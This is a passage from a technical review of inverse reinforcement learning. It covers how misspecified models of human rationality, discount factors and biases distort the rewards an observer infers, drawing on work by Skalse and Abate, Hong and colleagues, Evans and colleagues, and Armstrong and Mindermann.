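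The researchers then ran a small study in which seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Giving demonstrations was deliberately difficult because the agent moved six times a second and kept sliding in the same direction if the person pressed nothing. To infer each reward, the researchers estimated beta from that person's feedback on the other four rewards, which gave 35 trials.

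Using the estimated beta instead of 1 significantly improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the algorithm chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The tests treated the 35 trials as independent although they came from seven people, so these p-values are probably too low.

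In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry with a Bayesian method. They chose four values of beta, which produce behaviour ranging from nearly random to nearly optimal, and tested every combination of true and assumed value with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. With few demonstrations, their method did best when the assumed beta was below the true one. With more demonstrations, the results depended more on the assumed beta, but a slight underestimate was still better than an overestimate.

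One likely reason is that a lower beta keeps the observer closer to the prior, which prevents overfitting when there are few demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues compared the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action. Their test therefore supports a low beta for predicting behaviour, but does not show that the inferred reward is more accurate.

### When some choices are noisier than others

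Even with unlimited data and freedom to rescale the reward, a single beta fails if people are more careful in some states than in others. Suppose a person is half asleep at breakfast and alert at dinner. They prefer tea to coffee and fish to meat, each by a reward of 1. If they choose tea 73% of the time at breakfast and fish 98% of the time at dinner, their beta is about 1 at breakfast and 3.9 at dinner.

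An analyst who assumes a beta of 1 throughout will infer gaps of about 1 and 4. Both preferences have the right direction, but the trade-off between them is wrong. An assistant using this reward would give up the right drink at three breakfasts to secure the right dish at one dinner. It would expect a gain of 0.9, but the person would lose 2. No other single beta would help, because changing beta multiplies both gaps by the same factor.

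The same problem arises when an observer combines different kinds of feedback. Suppose a person's beta is 0.5 when steering a robot and 2 when comparing finished trajectories. If the observer learns about speed mainly from steering and about comfort mainly from comparisons, a shared beta will make comfort look four times as important, relative to speed, as it is. Assuming betas of 1 and 4 would still give the right trade-off, because only their ratio affects it.

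The relative noise also determines which kind of feedback is worth requesting. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) found that demonstrations were the best feedback early on, when the observer knew little about the reward, and that comparisons became better for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that this order depends on beta. Even when both kinds of feedback had the same beta, comparisons were more informative when it was low and demonstrations were more informative when it was high.

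A noisy person who can demonstrate any trajectory often picks one that gives little information about the reward. A comparison can restrict the choice to two trajectories that distinguish between the leading hypotheses. In one simulation, the true betas were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping the robot. Assuming a beta of 1 for all three hurt learning largely because the algorithm requested the wrong kind of feedback. In another simulation, the assumed beta was 10 and every true value was 1 or less, which hurt learning mainly because the algorithm misinterpreted the feedback.

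Pooling demonstrations from people with different abilities also requires knowing their relative betas. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a soft-optimal method that fixes each demonstrator's beta in advance, based on how suboptimal that demonstrator is said to be. The paper constructs a finite dataset of better and worse demonstrators, none of them optimal, for which every best-fitting reward leaves a constant suboptimality gap.

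### A different beta for each comparison

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let beta vary between individual judgements. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward to people's choices between pairs of AI answers and then train a language model to earn that reward. A second language model, the judge, estimated the probability D that the chosen answer reflected a cognitive bias, such as clinging to a first impression. For their larger dataset, the researchers then set

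beta = 1 / (1 + exp(−30 × (0.4 − D)))

Beta is 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5. The training loss for each comparison is −ln σ(beta × (r_chosen − r_rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The researchers simulated biased labels, without human participants, by marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. If every comparison has the same beta, the best-fitting reward is higher for the biased answer by ln 3 / beta. If each comparison has its own beta, the correct answer gets the higher reward when beta for the correct choices is more than three times beta for the biased choices. With betas of 0.95 for correct choices and 0.05 for biased ones, the correct answer's reward is higher by about 2.5.

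On about 2,900 test questions, a language model trained this way chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training. Training with a fixed beta of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 reduced accuracy to about 1.7% in each case. This fits Skalse's result, since a reward model that is free to rescale its output can compensate for any fixed beta. Assigning beta at random did not help either.

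The improvement came from the judge's information about which answers were biased. Across the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, overall accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than with the fixed-beta model. For the four kinds where the judge was close to guessing, the gain was at most one point. The judge had also received a correction based on 20 labelled examples of each bias.

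Beta is now a weight on each vote and no longer describes a person's noise. Someone with a positive beta chooses the better answer at least half the time, so no positive beta can describe people who choose the worse one three times out of four. Because beta depends on which answer the person chose, the formula also doesn't give proper probabilities. If the correct answer is better by 1, it gives 72% to choosing that answer and 49% to choosing the other, which add up to 121%. The method can still be useful, but it requires trusting the judge to decide which of people's choices express what they want. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that this risks paternalism.

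### How can anyone measure beta?

Behaviour depends only on the product of beta and the reward, so an observer can't separate beta from the reward's scale using behaviour alone. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem in competitive games, where a wrong temperature biases the scale of the inferred rewards. An observer who only wants to rank policies doesn't need to separate the two. If a prior or a normalisation fixes the size of the reward, the observer can estimate beta together with the reward's direction, which restores the freedom to rescale that the theorem requires.

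The observer can also find the relative noise of two kinds of feedback by using both to ask about the same preference. If a person picks option A 62% of the time when steering and 88% of the time when comparing, the log-odds are about 0.5 and 2. Beta is therefore about four times as high for comparisons, whatever the gap between the options.

This method does not work for breakfast and dinner, because the two choices involve different preferences. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets beta vary with the state. Beta cannot be separated from the reward using one person's data, so Lerner assumes that several people share the same goal but are careless in different states. The model still needs further restrictions, because if everyone is half asleep at breakfast, their choices look the same as if none of them cared much about their drink. Lerner reports recovering the parameters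 in a simple simulated grid, but did not run most of the planned experiments.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of the reward its own beta, since a demonstrator may neglect some features. The robot directs the demonstrator's attention to neglected features and then collects a second set of demonstrations. The method treats the reward as the same in both sets and the betas as different, so a change in behaviour indicates a change in attention. The robot must still assume how attentive the demonstrator was in one of the two sets, because behaviour depends only on the product of each feature's beta and its reward weight. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) instead gives each demonstrator a separate beta and their own error in perceiving the reward.

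As in the workshop, finding beta itself requires a known reward difference. Ghosal and colleagues supplied one by telling people what each colour was worth, then chose the beta that made those people's feedback most likely. In simulations, the average error in beta was only about 0.05. But this method assumes that people adopt the reward they are given and are equally careful when they pursue their own goals. It also measures beta per point in a game, and we can't tell from the game how many points a real preference is worth.

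Money can provide a common unit. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) suggests offering someone two identical options with different payments. If the payments differ by p, the probability of taking the larger one is 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × p)), where beta is the only unknown. The observer can estimate beta from these choices and divide it out of the results for other options. However, noticing which of two identical options pays more is much easier than comparing two different ones. If people make fewer mistakes on the easy question, the observer will overestimate beta for the hard ones.

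According to the paper, different options would also work in principle and would keep the difficulty realistic. Suppose the person at breakfast chooses tea 73% of the time when neither drink comes with a payment, and 50% of the time when coffee comes with €1. If payments affect choices in the same way as other rewards, the preference for tea is worth €1 and beta is about 1 per euro. At dinner, the person would also be indifferent if meat came with €1, although their beta is 3.9. The payment that makes someone indifferent doesn't depend on beta, so the equal payments show that the two preferences are equally strong.

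## How large an error can a slightly wrong behavioural model cause?

A wrong beta does little harm when the observer can rescale the reward, but most mistakes about how people choose change more than the reward's scale. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes the standard models can tolerate. In their setup, the observer assumes a behavioural model f, but the demonstrator's policy comes from a different model g. The observer sees the policy g(r*), where r* is the true reward, and infers a reward r' such that f(r') = g(r*). The model f is *robust* to misspecification with g if every such r' is close enough to r*, whatever r* is.

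The definition also requires that each policy g can produce be explained by some reward under f, since otherwise the observer would have no r' to infer. When f is exactly right, the observer must also infer a reward close enough to the true one.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for "close enough". The weaker one requires r' and r* to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Suppose a café customer's true rewards are 2 for tea, 1 for coffee and 0 for water. A Boltzmann-rational customer with these rewards would, at temperature 1, order tea 67% of the time, coffee 24% and water 9%. The real customer also orders tea 67% of the time, but orders water 24% and coffee 9%, because the water is next to the till. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer rewards of 2 for tea, 0 for coffee and 1 for water. These meet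 the weaker standard because tea is still best, but fail the stricter one because they rank water above coffee. If the café runs out of tea, an observer ordering for the customer would choose water, although the customer prefers coffee.

### What each model can absorb

Under the weaker standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates many errors. Skalse and Abate prove that the observer recovers the right optimal policies if, in every state, the demonstrator takes each action with positive probability and takes the best one most often. (Actions that tie for best must be equally likely.) The observer gives the highest action value to the most frequent action, so the optimal policies agree as long as that action is the best. How often the demonstrator takes the others doesn't matter. Most algorithms probably don't need every probability to be positive, since they would treat an action that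 never appears as a very rare one.

The theorem applies to the person who was half asleep at breakfast and alert at dinner but still chose the better option most often at both meals. It doesn't apply to someone who wants to quit smoking but lights a cigarette on most evenings. The converse also holds, so if the demonstrator's most common action is suboptimal in even one state, the observer gets the optimal policies wrong.

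Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only a wrong beta. A point about dimensions in Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* helps explain why. Describing a ranking of policies takes one number fewer than describing a policy, because rescaling a reward doesn't change the ranking. The policy can therefore change in only one direction without changing the inferred ranking, and in this model that change corresponds to a change in beta.

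The soft-optimal model is also robust only to a wrong temperature under the stricter standard. Under the weaker one, it is less robust than the Boltzmann-rational model, because a soft-optimal agent does not always take the best action most often. In the earlier four-option task, action A gives a reward of 1 and action B leads to four equally good options. Suppose each of those options now gives a reward of 2, so B is better. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator at temperature 1 takes B 73% of the time. An observer who assumes soft optimality will attribute part of B's frequency to the entropy bonus of ln 4, infer that each option gives a reward of only 0.61, and wrongly recommend A, even though the demonstrator took B most often.

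If an observer assumes perfect optimality, even one lapse by the demonstrator changes the answer, because the observer treats the actions the demonstrator takes as the set of best actions. This happened with the workshop operator who ran the machine hard on one day in a hundred. The stricter standard can almost never be met, even when the demonstrator is optimal, because optimal behaviour doesn't show how the inferior actions rank.

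### Measuring the distance between rewards

Both standards are all-or-nothing, so they can't distinguish a small error from a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore ask how far the inferred reward can be from the true one. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers would be misleading here, because it can be large even when the best actions are the same, as when every reward is doubled. It can also be tiny when the best actions differ. If two actions have payoffs of 0.01 and 0, swapping those payoffs barely changes the rewards but reverses which action is better.

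They use STARC, the scale behind the earlier results on transfer, which runs from 0 for identical rankings of policies to 1 for opposite ones. It removes the differences that don't affect the ranking and compares what is left:

1. Consider all the rewards that differ from r only by potential shaping or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average. Take the smallest of these, meaning the one with the lowest sum of squares.
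2. Divide it by its length, the square root of that sum, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The café has only one state, so potential shaping can only add a constant, and the first step just subtracts the average reward. The true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0 and −1. The inferred rewards of 2, 0 and 1 become 1, −1 and 0. Dividing each set by its length, √2, rescales it to length 1, and half the distance between the two is then 0.5.

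Under Skalse and Abate's formula, a distance of 0.5 between two rewards corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. That is a serious disagreement, but they overstate it by calling such rewards nearly orthogonal, since orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart.

The main argument for STARC is that it limits how much an observer can lose. If the inferred reward favours switching from one policy to another, the loss under the true reward is at most a constant times the STARC distance times the gap between the best and worst policies. A matching lower bound means that a large distance always makes some substantial loss possible. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. But because the loss is relative to that gap, a mistake about someone who barely cares counts as much as one about someone who cares a great deal.

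### A slightly wrong discount factor

Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between a cake now and a concert one step later. The concert must be worth 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as much as the cake. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 will infer that it is worth twice as much. If the concert and a meal worth 1.5 cakes were both available immediately, the person would choose the meal, but the analyst would choose the concert for them.

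A smaller mistake about the discount factor does less harm here. An analyst who assumes 0.89 infers that the concert is worth 1.12 cakes. The same is true in the workshop. Suppose a soft-optimal operator with a discount factor of 0.9 runs the machine gently on 63.5% of working days, and the observer knows every reward except the repair cost, which is actually 2. At temperature 1, the observer estimates a cost of 2.04 if they assume a discount factor of 0.89, and 4.76 if they assume 0.5.

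In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that any mistake about gamma can prevent the observer from recovering exactly the right optimal policies, but they wrote that a small mistake would "presumably" give similar results. They later proved that this is not guaranteed. For all three standard models, in any environment where actions affect what happens next, no mistake about gamma is small enough to guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5.

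The trouble comes from the part of the reward that behaviour leaves undetermined. Suppose the demonstrator is soft-optimal with discount factor gamma, and the observer assumes gamma' instead. The earlier reward formula, with gamma' in place of gamma, gives every reward r' that fits, one for each function v of the state. Adding and subtracting gamma times the expected v in the next state turns it into

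r'(s, a) = [lambda × ln pi(a | s) + v(s) − gamma × (expected v)] + (gamma − gamma') × (expected v)

At the true discount factor, the part in square brackets is the true reward up to harmless shaping. The last term is the error, and its size depends on both v and the mistake about gamma. If gamma is 0.9, gamma' is 0.89 and v varies by 10 between states, the error varies by at most 0.1 per step. If v varies by 10,000, the error can vary by 100 per step and outweigh everything learned from the behaviour. Reversing the sign of v reverses the error, so two rewards that fit the behaviour equally well can rank policies in almost opposite orders. The true reward cannot be close to both, which is why the theorem has a limit of 0.5. In the workshop, the error stayed small because the observer knew the other rewards and so could not choose v.

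By this formula, if a prior keeps v from varying by more than 10, the error can change the comparison between two policies by at most 1 in total discounted reward. An observer who sets v to zero avoids the error, because the resulting reward, lambda × ln pi, does not involve gamma. But, as before, that reward only restates the behaviour and may be useless in a new environment.

Skalse and Abate, in their paper on partial identifiability, are less hopeful about such remedies. They argue that restricting only the true reward, or only which fitting reward the algorithm picks, would leave the results largely unchanged. Restricting both can help, but only if the true reward satisfies the restriction. For example, if people cared about only a single transition, shaping could not turn one possible reward into another, but then the discount factor wouldn't affect which policies are optimal anyway.

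Mistakes about the transition probabilities cause the same problem. If the observer assumes T' instead of T, the error term becomes

gamma × Σ (T(s' | s, a) − T'(s' | s, a)) × v(s'), summing over next states s'

Suppose a shortcut is blocked on 10% of days and the observer thinks it is blocked on 11%. If v is 10 higher when the road is open, the inferred reward for taking the shortcut is off by 0.09. If v is 10,000 higher, the error is 90. Skalse and Abate prove their theorem by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes. An observer could rule this out by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and action, but v could still be chosen freely.

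These theorems compare the true and inferred rewards using the same discount factor and transition probabilities. An analyst can sometimes do better by using the same wrong discount factor both to infer the reward and to plan with it. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the environment stays the same, the analyst correctly identifies the most frequent actions as the best ones. For example, an analyst who thinks the concert is worth two cakes, and then halves its value because it arrives a step later, correctly concludes that the person is indifferent. The errors no longer cancel when the analyst applies the reward to a different delay.

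### Small changes in the policy

Even with the right discount factor and transition probabilities, the observed policy never exactly matches the assumed one, because the demonstrator may have small quirks and any finite log has sampling error. Skalse and Abate prove that a small change in the policy is guaranteed to cause only a small error in the inferred reward if and only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models, meets this condition for any error tolerance below 1, the maximum STARC distance.

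The proof uses rewards close to zero. At temperature 1, a person who values A at 0.01 more than B picks A 50.25% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference, and the STARC distance between the two reward functions is 1. However, acting on the wrong preference would reduce the person's reward by only 0.01 per choice.

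Skalse and Abate acknowledge that people are unlikely to have such tiny rewards and that algorithms are unlikely to infer them. They prove that requiring every reward to have some minimum size doesn't help if size means the length of the whole reward vector, because shaping can make that vector long without making a tiny preference any stronger. For example, payoffs of 100.01 and 100 are both large, but choosing between them changes the payoff by only 0.01.

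Removing the shaping first, as STARC does, and then putting limits on what remains works better. If one of two options is always better by at least 0.5, the person picks it at least 62% of the time, and no error smaller than 24 percentage points can reverse the inferred preference. With three or more actions, there must also be an upper limit. Suppose the café customer's rewards are either 200 for tea, 190 for coffee and 0 for water, or 200 for tea, 0 for coffee and 190 for water. The customer orders tea more than 99.99% of the time in both cases, so a tiny error could swap coffee and water, although the two reward functions are 0.84 apart.

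With both limits in place and finitely many states and actions, a small enough change in the policy guarantees a small error in the reward under either noisy model. Rewards that are far apart then always produce policies that differ by at least some fixed positive amount. That amount may be very small, so the guarantee could still require an enormous log.

### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They describe the reward by parameters θ, which the observer estimates by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the estimated and true parameters, and the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and assumed policies.

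Their first theorem shows that a slightly wrong behavioural model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed one, in every state and for every reward. Each recorded action is also the single most likely one under the demonstrator's policy. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

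In their example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1, and the reward is a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ). A θ near 0 favours low numbers and a θ near 1 favours high ones. Suppose the observer sees one choice, 0.99, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but people with such a low θ have a quirk, which makes them a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number from a minute interval around 0.99. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they pick from it only about six times in 10,000, so the assumed policy is almost exactly right. (Hong and colleagues use a choice of exactly 1, but the reward there is zero for every θ, so it would not point to a θ near 1.)

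They call this construction adversarial because the quirk lies exactly where the data fall. The argument that it is likely is also weak. Although 0.99 is the most probable single number, a typical log of the person's choices would contain nothing from that interval.

Their second theorem gives a limit on the error:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × (divergence between the real and assumed policies)

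The divergence is evaluated at the true reward and averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The constant c comes from assuming *strong log-concavity*, which requires the log-probability of each action, as a function of θ, to curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c.

With unlimited data, the estimate maximises the average log-likelihood under the observer's model. Because of the curvature, the log-likelihood at the true θ is lower by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the estimate and the true θ. This drop can't be larger than the divergence, because no fitted policy can predict the demonstrator better than the demonstrator's own policy does. Combining the two inequalities gives the bound. Hong and colleagues' published proof drops a term that can be negative. The proof here avoids that problem and needs the curvature only in the observer's model. For small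 errors, the divergence grows with the square of the error in the action probabilities, so the error in θ is at most proportional to the error in the probabilities.

### The dispute over the assumptions

The bound is less useful when c is small. Suppose there are two actions, the temperature is 1, and θ is the reward gap between the actions. The curvature is then p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the better action. This is 0.20 at a gap of 1 but only 0.0066 at a gap of 5. If gaps of up to 5 are possible, the factor 2/c is about 300. If the gap has no upper limit, c is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

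Strong log-concavity can also fail in less extreme cases. It roughly requires that an action which becomes less attractive as θ rises never becomes attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where going up from the centre is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can be close in parameter distance and still rank policies very differently, or far apart and rank them identically. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems don't have, and do little to examine whether strong log-concavity usually holds.

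The last two objections are closely connected. If the parameters allow any potential shaping, some changes to θ leave the policy the same, so the log-probabilities are flat in those directions and c must be zero. Hong and colleagues describe whether the data determine the reward as a separate question from whether the model is wrong. The two questions cannot be separated for the discount factor, because the error is the mistake about gamma multiplied by v, which the data do not determine.

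Hong and colleagues also bound how much a wrong discount factor can change the policy. With k actions and rewards of at most R in size, the divergence is no more than

2 × k × R × |gamma − gamma'| / ((1 − gamma) × (1 − gamma'))

For the workshop, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is about 7.3, while the actual divergence is below 0.0001. The bound is very loose, but it is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems. Similar discount factors do produce similar policies, but the dispute is about whether similar policies must come from similar rewards.

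### What the experiments test

Hong and colleagues tested their theory on three simulated grids of 32 squares. An agent could stop at a nearby waypoint with a reward of 1 or walk past lava that would trap it to reach a more distant goal. It slipped in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The goal's reward was 3, and the observer had to infer it from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping, and others had a discount factor below the true 0.98. For both kinds of demonstrator, the error in the inferred reward rose steadily with the divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the observer's model of it, and small divergences led to small errors.

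The results were similar in a spacecraft-landing game, where the observer inferred the horizontal position of the landing pad from 10,000 recorded actions. The simulated demonstrators either misjudged the power of the thrusters or had not finished learning to play.

The researchers then recorded ten people playing a version of the game with simpler controls. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the pooled recordings and used it as the demonstrator. The observer's model mixed this human policy with a near-optimal one. As the share of the human policy rose, the error in the inferred position fell, and there was no sign that a nearly correct model could cause a very large error.

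This is encouraging evidence about human mistakes that were not designed to cause trouble. But the observer's model improved only by moving directly towards the right answer, so the test doesn't show what happens when a model is slightly wrong in some other way. Every experiment also had only one unknown number, so the observer could not choose v, and the failure in Skalse and Abate's theorems could not occur.

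Skalse and Abate prove that badly wrong rewards can fit the behaviour, but not that algorithms tend to choose them. An observer who needs only the position of a landing pad can reasonably expect a small modelling mistake to cause a small error, but one who fits a flexible neural network to an unknown reward cannot, unless something other than the demonstrations limits v.

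## Can the behavioural model be made more human, or learned from data?

People often repeat the same mistake. A Boltzmann model treats each repetition as an independent error, so it makes a long run of identical mistakes very unlikely. An observer who relies on the model will therefore take the mistake for a preference. Lowering beta makes the observer draw weaker conclusions from every choice, but it doesn't describe which way a person tends to err.

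Suppose Alice has nine days to write a report. Writing it takes a day and gives her a reward of −1 for the effort, and the finished report gives her a reward of 2.6 the next day. She puts it off for eight days and writes it on the ninth. An observer assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational at temperature 1 and doesn't mind delay, and at first considers it equally likely that the report is worth 2.6 to her or nothing. If it is worth 2.6, writing today and writing tomorrow are equally good until the last day, so the model gives her a 50% chance of waiting on each of the first eight days. If it is worth nothing, the chance is 73%. By the end of the eighth day, the observer's odds that she doesn't value the report are 21 to 1, and they are still 7 to 1 after she has written it.

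Steinhardt and Evans simulated a similar case in which the observer also had to infer how noisy Alice was. After Alice had waited six days, an observer who assumed noisy optimality was very confident that the task was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished on the last day, the estimate rose only to about where it had started, because the observer now attributed the whole sequence to noise.

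A second observer allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd. This observer never became confident that Alice didn't care. With k at 1, the value to her of writing the report after d more days is

−1 / (1 + d) + 2.6 / (2 + d)

which is 0.30 for today, 0.37 for tomorrow and 0.32 for the day after. Every day she decides to write it tomorrow, until there is no tomorrow left.

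False beliefs cause similar problems. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that the person knew it was closed might infer that they wanted a walk.

### Writing the bias into the model

The direct remedy is to put the bias into the behavioural model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs. It distinguishes *naive* people, who expect to stick to today's plan, from *sophisticated* ones, who foresee that they won't.

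Alice is naive. If she were sophisticated, she would know that on days 7 and 8 she would rather wait. On day 6, she would therefore compare writing now, worth 0.30, with writing three days later, worth 0.27, and she would write. The same reasoning applies three days earlier, so she would finish the report on day 3. The two versions of Alice have the same reward and discounting but finish six days apart.

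In Evans and colleagues' simulations, an agent walks through a neighbourhood to find lunch. A naive agent who prefers the vegetarian café takes the shortest route, passes a donut shop and gives in. A sophisticated agent takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Their algorithm considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, and calculates how probable each is given the agent's path.

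In one test, the agent ate donuts on two days and went to the café on the third, by the long route. The algorithm inferred a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three days, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. The standard error is 7 percentage points, so that result is hardly distinguishable from an even split. The agent was imaginary, so the comparison can show that people reason similarly to the algorithm, but not that the inferred preference is correct.

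A richer model also allows more explanations of the same behaviour. The agent who ended up at the donut shop might not have known that a nearer branch was open, or might have preferred the farther one. When Evans and colleagues didn't tell people what the agent knew, both the people and the algorithm favoured explanations like these over temptation.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine consider people who plan well but misunderstand what their actions do, like a driver who skids on ice after underestimating the car's inertia. The model assumes that a person is soft-optimal under their own beliefs about the transition probabilities. The observer first watches the person perform tasks with known rewards and uses the soft Bellman equation to look for the beliefs that best explain the actions, then uses those beliefs to infer rewards in new tasks.

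One known task isn't enough to identify a person's beliefs about what their actions do. If the person is trying to reach a single target, a belief that every action leads straight to it explains anything they do. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, and sometimes also assume that the person's beliefs differ from reality only in which action has which effect. On a simulated grid, ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the reward of a demonstrator with mistaken beliefs, but it succeeded when it used the learned beliefs. Estimating the beliefs and the reward together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

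They also asked 12 people to play a game of landing a spacecraft. The beliefs that best explained the players' actions corresponded to a slower version of the game. A program then replaced each action with one whose real effect matched what the player seemed to expect, and the players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. This is good evidence that the learned model helped people. It is weaker evidence about their beliefs, since slow reactions could also make someone play as if the game were slower. The study also did not infer anyone's reward.

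An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose a commuter's rewards are 2 for the train, 1 for the bus and 0 for a taxi, but the commuter doesn't know that a train line has opened. At temperature 1, they take the bus 73% of the time and a taxi 27% of the time. An observer who thinks they could have taken the train will infer that they strongly dislike trains, although the train would suit them best. The inferred gap between the bus and the taxi is still correct, because softmax satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) classifies mistakes about the available options and finds that some kinds neither help nor harm on average.

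### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that biased people can reveal more about their rewards than rational ones, provided that the observer knows the bias. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including ordinary Boltzmann noise, by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Some of the simulated people were too optimistic about random outcomes, some planned only a few steps ahead, and some cared only about the highest reward along the way.

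The first experiment used 20 random tasks, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible rewards. The observer knew the type and strength of the bias, watched 3, 15 or 30 steps, and calculated the exact posterior. The researchers scored each posterior by its *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better. With 30 steps, every bias except a model of how people perceive gains and losses had some strength at which the observer did better than with a perfectly rational person. Strong optimism helped most of the eight biases tested. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the biases, because the researchers picked the best strength for each one from the same results.

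A second experiment, on a small grid with icy squares and holes, gave similar results and shows why a bias can help. A rational walker always went around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward was worth 1 or 0. A walker who planned only five steps ahead went to the nearer reward if it was worth anything. An observer could therefore tell whether the nearer reward was worth 1 or 0 from the short-sighted walker's path, but not from the rational walker's.

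The third experiment simulated a driver merging into a lane between two cars. The four possible rewards differed in how much the driver cared about speed.

| Steps the driver planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, so the observer learned almost nothing, and its probability for each reward stayed near the initial 25%. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot. Levine and Koltun's local method showed the same pattern. The similarity between its estimated reward weights and the true ones was 0.999 at three steps and 0.350 at seven, where 1 is a perfect match. The method's search started at the true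 weights, so the result shows how much information the behaviour contained but not how easily an algorithm could extract it.

The observer needs to know which bias the person has. When the observer assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with a beta of 10 but the person had some other bias, the inferred reward could be worse than the observer's initial guess. For example, an observer who sees a short-sighted walker settle for a small reward will conclude that the larger, more distant one isn't worth much more.

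An approximate model was often enough. Observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality. This was true even when they confused a short planning horizon with a low discount factor. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task for a robot, so that the observer would at least know their bias. All the demonstrators in the study were simulated, and each had a single bias, so it is unclear how well a partly correct model would work for a person with several.

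### Can an observer learn the bias and the reward together?

Since nobody has a complete list of human biases, it is tempting to learn the behavioural model from the same data as the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. They use the word *planner* for what has so far been the behavioural model f. Their argument has six steps:

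1. A person's behaviour comes from a planner and a reward, and an observer sees only the policy that the two produce together.
2. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects them. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns that policy.
3. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward, and the observer needs some other way to choose between pairs of planner and reward. An obvious candidate is simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair.
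4. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy.
5. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that maximises immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. These are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.
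6. A pair that matches human judgement about what counts as a mistake is more complex than these.

The first five steps are sound, as long as the programming language doesn't make simple operations artificially long. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time as part of its complexity makes no difference.

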